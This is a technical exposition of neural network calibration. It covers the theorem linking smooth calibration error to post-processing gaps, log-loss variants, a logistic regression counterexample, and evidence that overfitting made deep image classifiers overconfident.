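Because of the slope limit, the corrections to two forecasts can differ by at most the distance between the forecasts. An allowed correction can therefore merge two forecasts or double the distance between them, but it can't reverse their order. For 0.49 and 0.51, the best allowed correction moves both to 0.50. This lowers the loss from 0.2601 to 0.25, so the gap is about 0.010.

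The limit allows a full correction of the forecaster who gives 90% and 10% where the frequencies are 70% and 30%. The ideal correction is −0.2 at 90% and +0.2 at 10%. These two values differ by 0.4, which is less than the 0.8 between the forecasts. The correction therefore removes the whole calibration part of the loss, so the gap is 0.04.

### The theorem and its proof

The main theorem holds for any forecaster and any distribution of the data:

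$$\mathrm{smCE}(f)^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{pGap}(f) \;\le\; 2\,\mathrm{smCE}(f).$$

A small gap forces the smooth calibration error to be small, and the other way round. The proof begins by multiplying out the squared loss after a correction $\eta$:

$$E\big[(y-f-\eta(f))^2\big] = E\big[(y-f)^2\big] - 2E\big[(y-f)\,\eta(f)\big] + E\big[\eta(f)^2\big].$$

So the correction lowers the loss by

$$2E\big[(y-f)\,\eta(f)\big] - E\big[\eta(f)^2\big].$$

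The first term is twice what the gambler in the previous section earns on average when the stake equals the correction. The second term reduces the correction's benefit by an amount that grows with the size of the correction.

The upper bound holds because every allowed correction is also an allowed stake, since it lies between −1 and 1 and has slope at most 1. Its profit can't exceed the smooth calibration error, and the cost can't be negative, so no correction can lower the loss by more than $2\,\mathrm{smCE}(f)$.

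The lower bound turns a profitable bet into a correction. Let $w$ be an allowed stake with average profit $\beta = E[w(f)(y-f)]$, where $\beta$ is positive, and use the scaled-down stake $\beta w$ as the correction. Since $\beta$ is at most 1, the slope stays within the limit. The loss falls by

$$2\beta \cdot \beta - \beta^2 E\big[w(f)^2\big] \;\ge\; 2\beta^2 - \beta^2 = \beta^2,$$

because $w$ never exceeds 1 in size. Choosing stakes whose profit comes as close as possible to the smooth calibration error gives the bound. One detail remains, which is that the corrected forecast could fall below 0 or rise above 1. Replacing it with 0 or 1 in those cases brings it closer to the outcome, whichever outcome occurs, and Błasiok and colleagues check that this doesn't make the correction steeper than allowed.

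For the forecaster with 90% and 10%, the smooth calibration error is 0.08, so the gap must lie between $0.08^2 = 0.0064$ and $2 \times 0.08 = 0.16$, and it is 0.04. One choice of best stakes is +0.4 at the forecast 10% and −0.4 at 90%. Multiplying these by 0.08, as in the proof, moves the forecasts only to 13.2% and 86.8% and lowers the loss by about 0.012. The multiple in the proof is this small because stakes can be as large as 1, and a larger multiple could then overshoot. Here the stakes are only 0.4, and multiplying them by 0.5 gives the full correction.

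| Forecaster | Smooth calibration error | Lower bound on gap | Gap | Upper bound on gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 0.49 and 0.51, each on the wrong side | 0.0051 | 0.00003 | 0.0101 | 0.0102 |
| Gives 60% to a fair coin | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Gives 90% and 10% | 0.08 | 0.0064 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Gives 50% on every day, rain or dry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row nearly reaches the upper bound, and the second exactly reaches the lower one. Błasiok and colleagues used examples of these two kinds to prove that the theorem's constants are the best possible. In the first row, the predictions 0.49 and 0.51 each have an error of 0.51, but the slope limit allows a correction of only 0.01 to each. When the correction is this small compared with the error, its square is negligible, and the loss falls roughly in proportion to the correction's size. For the coin in the second row, a single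 correction of −0.1 removes the whole error, and the loss falls by the square of the error.

### How little a low loss guarantees

A squared loss close to that of $f^*$ limits the calibration part of the loss, and the theorem turns this into a limit on smooth calibration error. If the loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, post-processing can lower it by at most $\varepsilon$, so

$$\mathrm{smCE}(f) \le \sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

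This guarantee is weak because of the square root. An excess loss of 0.01 allows a smooth calibration error of 0.1. The 60% forecast for a fair coin shows that this can happen, since its loss is 0.26 instead of 0.25 but it is off by 10 percentage points. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, the excess loss must be at most 0.0001.

The gap is more useful than the excess loss because it excludes the loss caused by what the network fails to learn about the inputs. The network that predicts 50% every day has an excess loss of 0.25, but its gap is zero. One can therefore judge a network's calibration without knowing how good the best possible forecaster would be.

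### Log loss and corrections to the logits

Most classifiers are trained on log loss, but the theorem fails if log loss simply replaces squared loss in the definition of the gap. Suppose that half of all cases have a true probability of 10% and the other half 90%, and that a network gives them forecasts of 0.01% and 99.99%. The forecasts are off by about 10 percentage points, and the smooth calibration error is about 0.05. Moving them to 10% and 90% is a gradual correction, and it lowers the log loss from 0.92 to 0.33. This drop of 0.60 is about twelve times the smooth calibration error, far more than the theorem's factor of 2. If the forecasts are instead 0.000001% and 99.999999%, the smooth calibration error is still about 0.05, but the drop is 1.5. The drop grows without limit as the forecasts approach 0 and 1.

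Log loss can change enormously when a probability near 0 or 1 changes slightly. On the logit scale, a change from 0.01% to 10% is large, from −9.2 to −2.2. Błasiok and colleagues therefore apply corrections to the logits. This also matches how networks work, because new layers are usually added before the final sigmoid, where the forecast is still a logit.

In this version, a correction replaces the logit $t$ with $t + \eta(t)$, where $\eta$ has slope at most 1 and lies between −4 and 4. The logit gap, $\mathrm{pGap}_{\text{logit}}$, is the most that such a correction can lower the expected log loss. The matching calibration error, $\mathrm{smCE}_{\text{logit}}$, is the gambler's best average profit when the stakes lie between −1 and 1 as before, but depend on the logit and have slope at most 1/4. Then

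$$2\,\mathrm{smCE}_{\text{logit}}(f)^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{pGap}_{\text{logit}}(f) \;\le\; 4\,\mathrm{smCE}_{\text{logit}}(f).$$

The constants come from the sigmoid, whose slope is at most 1/4. As a function of the logit, the log loss is $\ln(1+e^t) - yt$, and its slope is $f - y$, the forecast minus the outcome. Because $f$ is the sigmoid of the logit, this slope changes by at most 1/4 per unit of the logit. Adding $\delta$ to a logit therefore lowers the loss by at most $(y-f)\,\delta$ and at least $(y-f)\,\delta - \delta^2/8$. The upper bound follows because dividing any allowed correction by 4 gives an allowed stake, so the correction can't gain more than four times the best profit. For the lower bound, if stakes $w$ have profit $\beta$, the correction $4\beta w$ gains at least $4\beta^2 - 16\beta^2/8 = 2\beta^2$.

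If a correction can move each logit by at most 4, the network that gives 0.01% and 99.99% no longer breaks the rule. The correction can move its logits only from ∓9.2 to ∓5.2, which lowers the loss by 0.39. That is less than 0.40, which is four times the logit calibration error of 0.10.

For the forecaster with 90% and 10%, the correction lowers the log loss from 0.765 to 0.611 nats, the unit for log loss with natural logarithms. This gap of 0.154 lies within the theorem's bounds, which are 0.024 and 0.44 for a logit calibration error of about 0.11. The correction moves the logits from ±2.20 to ±0.85, dividing both by about 2.6. Dividing all logits by one number, called the temperature, is one of the simplest corrections in use. It removes the whole gap here because the two errors are symmetric. If the event happened in 10% of the cases with the 10% forecast, no single temperature could correct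 the 90% forecasts without making the 10% forecasts miscalibrated, but a more flexible function of the logit could.

The logit calibration error is never smaller than the ordinary smooth calibration error. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so a stake with slope at most 1 in the forecast has slope at most 1/4 in the logit and is allowed under both definitions. If the logit gap is $g$ nats, the smooth calibration error is therefore at most $\sqrt{g/2}$. For the 60% forecast for a fair coin, $g$ is about 0.020, which gives a limit of about 0.10, almost exactly the true error. Błasiok and Nakkiran later proved conversely that the logit error is at most a constant times the square root of the ordinary one. Together, these bounds mean that if one error is close to zero, the other is too.

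Błasiok and colleagues extended the theorem to every proper loss that, like log loss, can be written as $\psi(t) - yt$, where $t$ is a transformed forecast and $\psi$ is a convex function whose slope changes at a limited rate. They consider these conditions mild enough to cover all the proper losses in common use.

### More than two labels

Błasiok and colleagues proved their results for yes-or-no questions. Nakkiran and colleagues give a version for any number of labels, and for log loss its proof takes only a few lines. Write the outcome $y$ as a list with a 1 at the label that occurred and a 0 everywhere else, and let $f$ be the network's list of probabilities. The slope of the log loss with respect to the logits is $f - y$, one number per label. Adding a small multiple $s$ of a correction $w$ to the logits therefore lowers the expected loss by approximately

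$$s \cdot E\big[\langle y - f,\, w\rangle\big],$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If this average is positive, a small step along $w$ lowers the loss, and if it is negative, a small step in the opposite direction does. If it is zero, no step along $w$ helps, whatever its size, because log loss is a convex function of the logits and so has no lower point beyond a flat one.

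When no allowed correction lowers a network's loss, the kind of calibration it has depends on which corrections one allows. If a correction can only raise or lower the logit of the top answer, by an amount that depends on the confidence, the network has perfect confidence calibration. If a correction can change every logit, by amounts that depend on the whole list of probabilities, the network has full calibration.

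The earlier classifier is 80% confident on every picture, which is too low for cats and too high for dogs. A correction that depends only on confidence can't lower its loss, because 80% is right on average, so the classifier is locally optimal for that family of corrections. But a correction that also depends on the predicted label can lower the loss by raising the confidence for cats and lowering it for dogs.

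### Why a deep network might be locally optimal

Local optimality and near-calibration are almost the same condition, so one doesn't explain the other. Explaining why a trained network is calibrated requires a separate reason to expect that no simple correction would lower its loss. Błasiok and colleagues offer three informal reasons and prove idealized versions of two of them.

A few extra layers can compute a gradual function of a single number. If such a function would noticeably lower a leading network's loss on new data, its developers could have gotten the same improvement by adding layers and retraining, and they probably would have done so. This assumes that retraining finds nearly the best weights for the added layers.

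An idealized procedure finds the model with the lowest expected squared loss at one size, then at a size large enough to represent that model with any allowed correction. If the larger size lowers the loss by more than some amount $\alpha$, the procedure moves up to that size and repeats the comparison. Otherwise it keeps the smaller model. It must stop within about $1/\alpha$ rounds, because the loss starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0. No allowed correction can lower the final model's loss by more than $\alpha$, so its gap is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the procedure takes at most about 100 rounds and guarantees a smooth calibration error of at most 0.1. But it must find the best model of each size, and no training method for neural networks is guaranteed to do that.

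Another reason is that training may favor simple networks. Suppose training minimizes the expected squared loss plus a penalty $\lambda\mu(f)$, where $\mu$ measures complexity, such as the number of layers. Suppose also that the family of models includes the corrected version of every model in it, and that a correction adds at most 1 to the complexity. Since the trained model $\hat f$ has the lowest total, every allowed correction $\kappa$ satisfies

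$$E\big[(y-\hat f)^2\big] + \lambda\mu(\hat f) \;\le\; E\big[(y-\kappa(\hat f))^2\big] + \lambda\mu(\hat f) + \lambda.$$

Canceling $\lambda\mu(\hat f)$ leaves a gap of at most $\lambda$, and so a smooth calibration error of at most $\sqrt{\lambda}$. The argument up to this point is a proof. Many deep learning researchers also believe, more informally, that ordinary training acts as if it included such a penalty even when the developer adds none. Nobody has worked out exactly what the penalty would be.

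*L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2025) replaces the abstract penalty with a standard one, $\lambda$ times the model's squared norm, and replaces the expected loss with the average loss on a finite training set. It proves that the smooth calibration error on the training data is at most the square root of $\lambda$ plus the amount by which the optimizer missed the minimum. The bound for new data has extra terms that shrink as the training set grows.

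Their bound requires the same closure under corrections, and Fujisawa and Futami found that this condition often fails for kernel methods, which base each forecast on the input's similarity to the training examples. With the Laplace kernel, a common measure of similarity, the condition holds when the input is a single number but fails when it is several numbers. With the Gaussian kernel, another common measure, it fails in both cases. A weaker bound still applies when the condition fails, but even with a million training examples and the most favorable $\lambda$, it allows a smooth calibration error of almost 0.4.

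The third reason concerns the optimizer, stochastic gradient descent, which changes the weights in many small steps, each based on a few examples. In a deep enough network, it may be easy for this process to find the change from computing $f$ to computing a corrected version of $f$. If so, training would have made the correction before it ended. Błasiok and colleagues call this conjecture "informal and speculative", and they have no proof of an idealized version. Nakkiran and colleagues nonetheless base their account of language models on a similar assumption, that such models are nearly locally optimal for any correction they can easily learn. They suspect that the idea is much older than the 2023 work, and they find it plausible because it doesn't require the model to be anywhere near the best possible one.

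The theorem concerns the expected loss over the whole population of cases. It doesn't establish that training on a finite sample brings the gap close to zero, and Błasiok and colleagues acknowledge that they have no complete proof of this for neural networks. After training, a simple correction can still lower the loss. In a study of early stopping, Berta and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, for 300 passes over CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The calibration part of the log loss was still above zero when the loss on held-out images was lowest. On CIFAR-10 and two similar image collections, dividing the logits by a single fitted temperature significantly lowered the log loss on new images.

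## Why small networks can be miscalibrated at their lowest loss

A simple network may be unable to compute the correction that would calibrate its forecasts. The weights that minimize its loss can then produce miscalibrated forecasts, even with unlimited training data and a perfect optimizer. This can happen even when other weights would make the same network perfectly calibrated.

The smallest case is logistic regression, a neural network with no layers between input and output. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and applies the sigmoid. Błasiok and colleagues use logistic regression with a single number as input to refute the folklore belief that minimizing a proper loss is enough for calibration.

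### Two overlapping groups

Half the cases have label 0, with the input $x$ spread uniformly between −3 and 1. The other half have label 1, with $x$ spread uniformly between −1 and 3. The two labels are equally common between −1 and 1, so the true probability of label 1 there is 50%. It is 0% below −1 and 100% above 1.

Logistic regression gives the forecast $f(x) = 1/(1+e^{-(ax+b)})$, where training chooses the slope $a$ and the bias $b$. The two groups are mirror images, so the best bias is 0. The expected log loss is then

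$$L(a) = \frac14 \int_{-1}^{3} \ln\!\big(1+e^{-ax}\big)\,dx,$$

and it is lowest where its derivative is zero, which means

$$\int_{-1}^{3} \frac{x}{1+e^{ax}}\,dx = 0.$$

Solving this numerically gives a slope of about 1.45.

| Input $x$ | Share of cases | Forecasts of label 1 | Actual frequency of label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to −1 | 25% | 1% to 19% | 0% |
| −1 to 1 | 50% | 19% to 81% | 50% |
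| 1 to 3 | 25% | 81% to 99% | 100% |

For every forecast from 19% to 81%, the event happens half the time. The forecasts are too extreme where the groups overlap and too cautious everywhere else. More data would not change this, because the calculation already uses the whole population.

A calibrated forecaster was available. With a slope of 0, the model always gives 50%, which matches the overall frequency. But minimizing the loss leads away from it:

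| Forecaster | Log loss | Calibration part | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives 50% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Best logistic regression | 0.424 | 0.078 | 0.347 |
| True probability | 0.347 | 0 | 0.347 |

(Rounding makes the middle row add up to slightly more than its total.) Raising the slope from 0 to 1.45 adds 0.078 to the calibration part but takes 0.347 off refinement, so the total falls. The fitted model gives a different forecast to every $x$, so its forecasts keep all the information $x$ carries about the label. Mapping each forecast to the right value would recover the true probabilities, so the model's entire excess loss is miscalibration.

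How miscalibrated the model is depends on the measure. Błasiok and colleagues call it severely miscalibrated, and its ECE is about 0.12. But its smooth calibration error is only about 0.012, because the errors change sign at 19%, 50% and 81%, and stakes with a limited slope can't change fast enough to match them. The example proves that the lowest loss doesn't guarantee calibration, but it doesn't show that the smooth calibration error can be large.

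### Why a new temperature does not help

Dividing all logits by a temperature can't improve this model. At the lowest loss, the derivatives with respect to the bias and the slope are both zero:

$$E[f - y] = 0, \qquad E[x\,(f-y)] = 0.$$

Write $t = ax + b$ for the logit. Multiplying the second equation by $a$, the first by $b$, and adding them gives

$$E[t\,(f-y)] = 0.$$

This is the derivative of the log loss with respect to a rescaling of the logits. Since log loss is a convex function of the logits, a zero derivative means that no other scale gives a lower loss. The same result can be shown more directly. Dividing the logit by a temperature $T$ and adding a constant $c$ produces $(a/T)x + (b/T + c)$, which is another logistic regression on $x$, and no logistic regression on $x$ has a lower loss than the trained model. The same argument works with many inputs.

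In the earlier bet, a gambler breaks even against this model if the stake is a linear function of the logit. Calibration requires the gambler to break even with every other function of the logit too. For positive $x$, the forecasts in the overlap average 67% and come true 50% of the time, while those outside it average 93% and always come true. The two groups are equally common, so the model is about 5 points overconfident on average across them. But the cases outside the overlap have larger logits, and once each error is multiplied by its logit, the errors of the two groups cancel exactly.

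A correction with a bend does help. The best one within the slope limit of the logit version of the theorem sets every logit between −0.90 and 0.90 to zero, so all forecasts between 29% and 71% become 50%. Beyond that range, the new logit grows twice as fast as the old one. This correction lowers the log loss from 0.424 to 0.382, more than half the reduction that perfect relabeling would achieve.

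### What extra layers add

Many neural networks are built from units that compute $\max(0, z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a bias. Such a unit, called a ReLU, outputs zero up to some point and then rises in a straight line. Two of them are enough to compute the bent correction:

$$\kappa(t) = 2\max(0,\, t - 0.90) - 2\max(0,\, -t - 0.90).$$

A network that computes $t$ and passes it through these two units before the sigmoid could therefore have learned the correction during training. It could also do better than the correction, because the slope limit doesn't apply to training. With bends close to $x = -1$ and $x = 1$ and very steep slopes beyond them, the network can bring its log loss arbitrarily close to 0.347, the loss from predicting the true probability.

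A family of models is closed under post-processing if it contains every corrected version of each of its models. No allowed correction can lower the expected loss of the best model in a closed family, so the equivalence theorem implies that this model is calibrated. Decision trees are closed under post-processing, but logistic regression is not, because applying a nonlinear correction to its linear logit produces a nonlinear one.

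Networks of one fixed size generally aren't closed either, but a somewhat larger network can compute a smaller one's output and then correct it. The correction takes few extra units. If a function on the interval from 0 to 1 has slope at most 1, joining its values at the ends of $m$ equal subintervals with straight lines approximates it to within $1/(2m)$. Each line segment takes one ReLU, so ten units can approximate any allowed correction to within 0.05, and fifty can do so to within 0.01. These numbers are the same whether the network's input is a single number or a million pixels, because the correction depends only on the forecast.

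The extra units must come after the units that produce the forecast, because they take the forecast as input. Błasiok and colleagues therefore stress depth (the number of layers), and for calibration they advise minimizing the loss over models that can compute a rich set of corrections. They suggest that the lack of such corrections may be why logistic regression and some other models that preceded deep networks were often miscalibrated.

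The same principle applies to gradient-boosted trees, which combine many decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, prove that the lowest smooth calibration error reached on the training data within $T$ rounds is at most a constant divided by $T+2$. Their proof requires each tree to have at least as many levels as the input has features, so that it can isolate small boxes of inputs and approximate the needed corrections. They acknowledge that much shallower trees are often well calibrated in practice. Being able to represent every correction is therefore enough for calibration but may not be necessary.

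### Charging for each node

Even if a network with $n$ nodes has room for a correction, it might lower its loss more by using them all to tell inputs apart. It could then be miscalibrated at its lowest loss, although a network with a few more nodes would fix the problem.

One way around this is to choose the network's size during training by minimizing the loss plus a penalty on size, which is a form of structural risk minimization. As the previous section showed for the squared loss, if a correction adds at most $\lambda$ to the penalty, the best model's smooth calibration error is at most $\sqrt{\lambda}$. If the penalty is $c$ per node and corrections need $K$ nodes, then $\lambda = cK$, so the best network $f$ has a smooth calibration error of at most $\sqrt{cK}$.

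Because ReLU networks can only imitate some corrections approximately, the bound needs a small extra term. With $m$ straight pieces, a stake takes $m+1$ nodes to compute, and two more keep the corrected forecast between 0 and 1, so $K = m+3$. Replacing an arbitrary stake with its $m$-piece imitation costs the gambler at most $1/(2m)$, which gives

$$\mathrm{smCE}(f) \;\le\; \sqrt{c\,(m+3)} + \frac{1}{2m}.$$

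With a penalty of one millionth per node and 50 pieces, the smooth calibration error can't exceed about 0.017. The best network under this penalty has at most a million nodes, because a larger network's penalty would exceed the entire squared loss it could eliminate.

A very large penalty also produces calibration, but not in a useful way, because a constant forecast then minimizes the penalized loss. Fujisawa and Futami observed something similar in simulations with penalized logistic regression, where the forecasts all approached the base rate when the penalty became extremely large.

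### Why most sizes leave little to correct

Developers usually fix a network's size in advance instead of penalizing each node. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that the network with the lowest loss at a given size is still nearly calibrated, except at a limited number of sizes. The theorem also covers calibration within subgroups of the inputs, but the argument is easiest to follow for ordinary calibration.

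Let $\mathrm{OPT}_n$ be the lowest expected squared loss that any network with $n$ nodes can reach. If a gambler can earn an average profit of $\beta$ against the best such network, with stakes that a small network can compute, then the correction from the equivalence theorem's proof lowers the loss by at least $\beta^2$. The corrected network has $n+K$ nodes, so

$$\beta^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{OPT}_n - \mathrm{OPT}_{n+K}.$$

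A miscalibrated network can therefore be the best of its size only if adding $K$ nodes would noticeably reduce the lowest achievable loss. This can't happen at many sizes, because the lowest achievable squared loss starts at 1 or less, never rises as the network grows, and can't go below 0.

A size is unlucky if adding $K$ nodes lowers the best loss by more than $\alpha$. As the size increases in steps of $K$, the drops in the best loss add up to at most 1, so at most $1/\alpha$ of them can exceed $\alpha$. The sizes split into $K$ such sequences, one for each remainder when the size is divided by $K$, so at most $K/\alpha$ sizes are unlucky. At all other sizes, $\beta$ is at most $\sqrt{\alpha}$.

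With ten straight pieces and $\alpha = 0.0025$, the best network has a smooth calibration error of at most 0.1 at all but 5,200 sizes, or about half a percent of the sizes up to a million nodes. Stricter targets allow many more exceptions. An error of at most 0.02 with 50 pieces requires $\alpha = 0.0001$ and allows up to 530,000 exceptions, so this calculation guarantees nothing about a network with a few thousand nodes.

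These counts are upper limits, and Błasiok and colleagues don't show that neural networks have this many unlucky sizes. They also point out that developers choose sizes for reasons unrelated to calibration. If the choice is effectively random over a wide enough range, it will probably avoid the unlucky sizes. This gives less assurance for small networks, because their loss often still falls quickly as they grow. In the example with two overlapping groups, a few extra units remove almost all of the excess loss, and the best small model can be miscalibrated when the loss falls this quickly.

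The theorem requires nearly exact minimization over all networks of the chosen size. If training ends with a loss $\varepsilon$ above the minimum, the limit on $\beta$ becomes $\sqrt{\alpha+\varepsilon}$, so an excess of 0.01 allows an error of 0.1. This excess is measured from the loss of the best network of that size, which may be far from the perfect forecaster $f^*$. The theorem also assumes unlimited training data. Błasiok and colleagues call this model of training "highly unrealistic" and give no guarantee for the gradient methods that developers use.

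### What trained networks show

Futami and Nitanda analyze gradient descent for networks with a single hidden layer between the input and the output. They prove that the smooth calibration error on the training data becomes small if the layer is wide enough, training lasts long enough, and a certain transformation of the inputs separates the two labels with a margin. Smooth calibration error averages the errors $y-f$ after multiplying each by a weight between −1 and 1, so it can't exceed the average of $|y-f|$. On separable data, training drives all of these errors toward zero.

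Such a network is calibrated because it is nearly always right and nearly certain. This explains little about networks that are calibrated while making many mistakes, and it doesn't apply to the population as a whole in the example with overlapping groups, where half of the cases are coin flips. Futami and Nitanda note that calibration is a much weaker property than accuracy, so weaker assumptions should be enough.

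In experiments, however, networks that are small compared with their training data can be well calibrated. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, trained a small vision transformer, a type of image classifier with many layers, to tell cars from trucks. They used new images throughout training, drawn from a collection of 5 million synthetic ones, so the network couldn't benefit from memorizing them. Its binned ECE on images not used in training stayed at or below about 0.05 over a wide range of error rates, including early in training when it still made many mistakes.

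This fits the idea that training makes the simple corrections long before the network approaches the perfect forecaster. But the experiment doesn't test the failure seen in logistic regression, because a transformer has plenty of layers to compute a correction. A direct test would compare networks of increasing depth on a task where the shallowest need a bent correction. The small networks of the early 2000s were mostly well calibrated, which suggests that the failure is often mild in practice.

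Limited size is also a poor explanation for the overconfidence of larger networks. The last layer of a deep yes-or-no classifier is a logistic regression on the outputs of the previous layer. If training minimizes log loss exactly, without any penalty on the weights, the equation $E[t\,(f-y)] = 0$ therefore holds on the training data for a network of any depth. This means that the network can't be overconfident at every forecast level on that data. If forecasts above 50% were always too high and those below 50% always too low, $t\,(f-y)$ would be positive on average in every group of cases with the same forecast, and the overall average couldn't be zero.

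A network can therefore have the best possible temperature for its training images and still need a higher one for new images. This happens because its errors on the two sets differ, and adding layers to compute corrections won't necessarily remove that difference.

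## How overfitting made image classifiers overconfident

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues reported that large modern networks were poorly calibrated, unlike the small networks of the early 2000s. Their best-known comparison uses CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. On new photographs, a five-layer LeNet, an old design, had a binned ECE of 4.9%, while a 110-layer ResNet, a newer design, had a binned ECE of 16.5%.

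| Images | Network | ECE | Test error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.9% | 44.9% | 1.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.5% | 27.8% | 1.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet, 5 layers | 3.0% | 15.6% | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 4.6% | 6.2% | 0.33 |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.5% | 22.3% | 0.90 |

The ResNet was a much better classifier than LeNet. It was right on 72% of the CIFAR-100 test images, but its average confidence was roughly 16 points higher than its accuracy. Its log loss was still lower than LeNet's, because its better refinement outweighed its worse calibration. But much of the ResNet's loss was avoidable. Dividing all its logits by one fitted number lowered its loss from 1.50 to 1.04, while the same correction lowered LeNet's by less than 0.01.

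Overconfidence occurred in different network designs and with text as well as images. Most of the networks that Guo and colleagues tested, including some that classified news articles and movie reviews, had an ECE between 4% and 10%. The two clear exceptions, with an ECE below 1%, were networks that made very few mistakes.

### Depth, width and weight decay

Guo and colleagues varied several features of a network separately to find out what had changed since LeNet. They made a ResNet deeper while keeping the width of its layers fixed, then made a 14-layer ResNet wider. Both changes tended to lower the classification error, but they substantially increased the ECE. Even the smallest of these networks was somewhat miscalibrated.

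Batch normalization, which had made very deep networks practical, rescales the numbers passing between layers to keep their average and spread stable during training. In another experiment, adding it to a six-layer network improved accuracy slightly but made calibration worse, whether the learning rate (the size of the training steps) was high or low.

In their last test, Guo and colleagues varied weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights toward zero. Developers had come to use much less of it, and the best ImageNet classifiers of 2015 used about a tenth as much as those of earlier years. As Guo and colleagues added weight decay to the 110-layer ResNet, its calibration kept improving well past the amount that gave the best accuracy, so a developer who tuned the penalty for accuracy would have used too little for the best calibration.

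Guo and colleagues wrote that they "cannot claim causality" from these comparisons. A deeper network also differs from a shallow one in how fast it trains and how closely it fits its training images. Their most informative evidence comes from following a single network, again a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, through several hundred epochs (passes over the training images). At epoch 250 the learning rate dropped to a tenth of its previous value, and both the error and the log loss on test images immediately fell. After that, the test error fell further, from 29% to 27%, while the test log loss rose, which means the network was overfitting in its probabilities but not in its choice of labels.

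### Why confidence keeps rising

The explanation starts from how log loss treats an image the network already classifies correctly. If the correct label has logit $z_y$ and the other labels have logits $z_k$, the softmax gives the correct label the probability

$$p_y = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\neq y} e^{-(z_y - z_k)}}.$$

When the correct label has the highest logit, every difference $z_y - z_k$ is positive. Doubling all the logits doubles these differences, which raises $p_y$ and lowers the loss. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, scaling up the logits always lowers the training loss, so no finite scale minimizes it. Training then cannot reach a point where the condition from the previous section, $E[t\,(f-y)] = 0$, holds.

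New images differ from training images because the network gets some of them wrong. For example, suppose a two-label classifier's top logit leads the other by the same amount on every image, and the classifier is right on all of its training images and 90% of new ones.

| Lead of the top logit | Confidence | Training loss | Test loss | Confidence minus test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.313 | 0.413 | −17 points |
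| 2.2 | 90% | 0.105 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.418 | +8 points |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 0.800 | +10 points |

The test loss is lowest when the network's confidence matches its test accuracy. Training continues past this point because nothing in the training images indicates it. The training loss then keeps falling while the test loss rises, even though the network's answers stay the same. In the limit, the network has 100% confidence in every answer, so its expected calibration error (ECE) equals its error rate on new images.

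Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that if some setting of a linear classifier's weights classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent makes the weights grow forever. Moving the weights in the direction of that setting always lowers the loss on every example, so the gradient can't be zero at any finite setting. The weights grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so the logits after a million steps are only about twice as large as after a thousand.

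Their theorem may also explain why long training can make the predicted labels more accurate while making the probabilities worse. As the weights grow, they turn at a similarly slow pace toward the direction that separates the two labels by the widest margin. In one of their own training runs, the error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9% while the log loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18.

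If this account is right, the rise in test loss should come from the images a network misclassifies. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues tested this in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020), using a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. After epoch 150, the network's test log loss and ECE both rose markedly. The loss on correctly classified test images kept falling, so the misclassified ones accounted for the entire rise in loss. The network was becoming more certain of both its right and wrong answers. Over the same period, its last-layer weights grew larger than those of comparison networks that stayed better calibrated.

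Mukhoti and colleagues tried to reduce overconfidence by stopping training early, keeping the version of the network with the lowest ECE on held-out images. Calibration improved, but test error was significantly higher than after full training, because the later epochs had also been making the predicted labels more accurate.

### Calibration on training images and on new ones

Overfitting means that a network does better on its training data than on new data. Carrell and colleagues applied the same comparison to calibration itself:

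$$\text{test ECE} \;\le\; \text{training ECE} + \big|\,\text{test ECE} - \text{training ECE}\,\big|.$$

The inequality always holds, and it is useful because its two terms have different causes. The first depends on how well the network fits its training data. The second, the calibration generalization gap, depends on how much the network's calibration changes on new data.

Carrell and colleagues then made two empirical claims about networks trained on log loss. The first is that the training ECE is close to zero throughout training, even while the network makes many mistakes on its training images. The second is that the calibration generalization gap is no larger than the ordinary generalization gap, the difference between the test error and the training error. If both hold, a network's ECE on new data can't exceed its ordinary generalization gap by much.

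The main experiment compares two ways of training the small vision transformer that tells cars from trucks. The network that got new images in every epoch stayed well calibrated. Another network of the same design saw the same 10,000 images 100 times. For roughly the first 1,000 training steps it was also well calibrated, with an ECE below 0.05 on both training and test images, although it misclassified more than 20% of the test images. Around step 1,000 it began to give most images a confidence of 90% or more. By step 4,000 its training error and training ECE were both near zero, and its test ECE had risen almost to its test error, as in the last row of the table above.

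Eight more networks, trained on between 500 and 10,000 images, showed the same pattern. Those trained on fewer images made more mistakes on new ones, and the final test ECE rose linearly with the test error. Several other designs, including ResNets and older convolutional networks, also stayed within the second claim's limit throughout training, as did networks trained on all ten categories.

This account explains some of the earlier findings well. LeNet could be well calibrated on CIFAR-100 despite making more mistakes than the ResNet if it also made many on its training images, as one would expect of such a small network. Heavy weight decay can improve calibration while worsening accuracy, because it raises the training error and so narrows the gap. The account also predicts that more data or heavier data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) should reduce overconfidence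 without changing the network's size.

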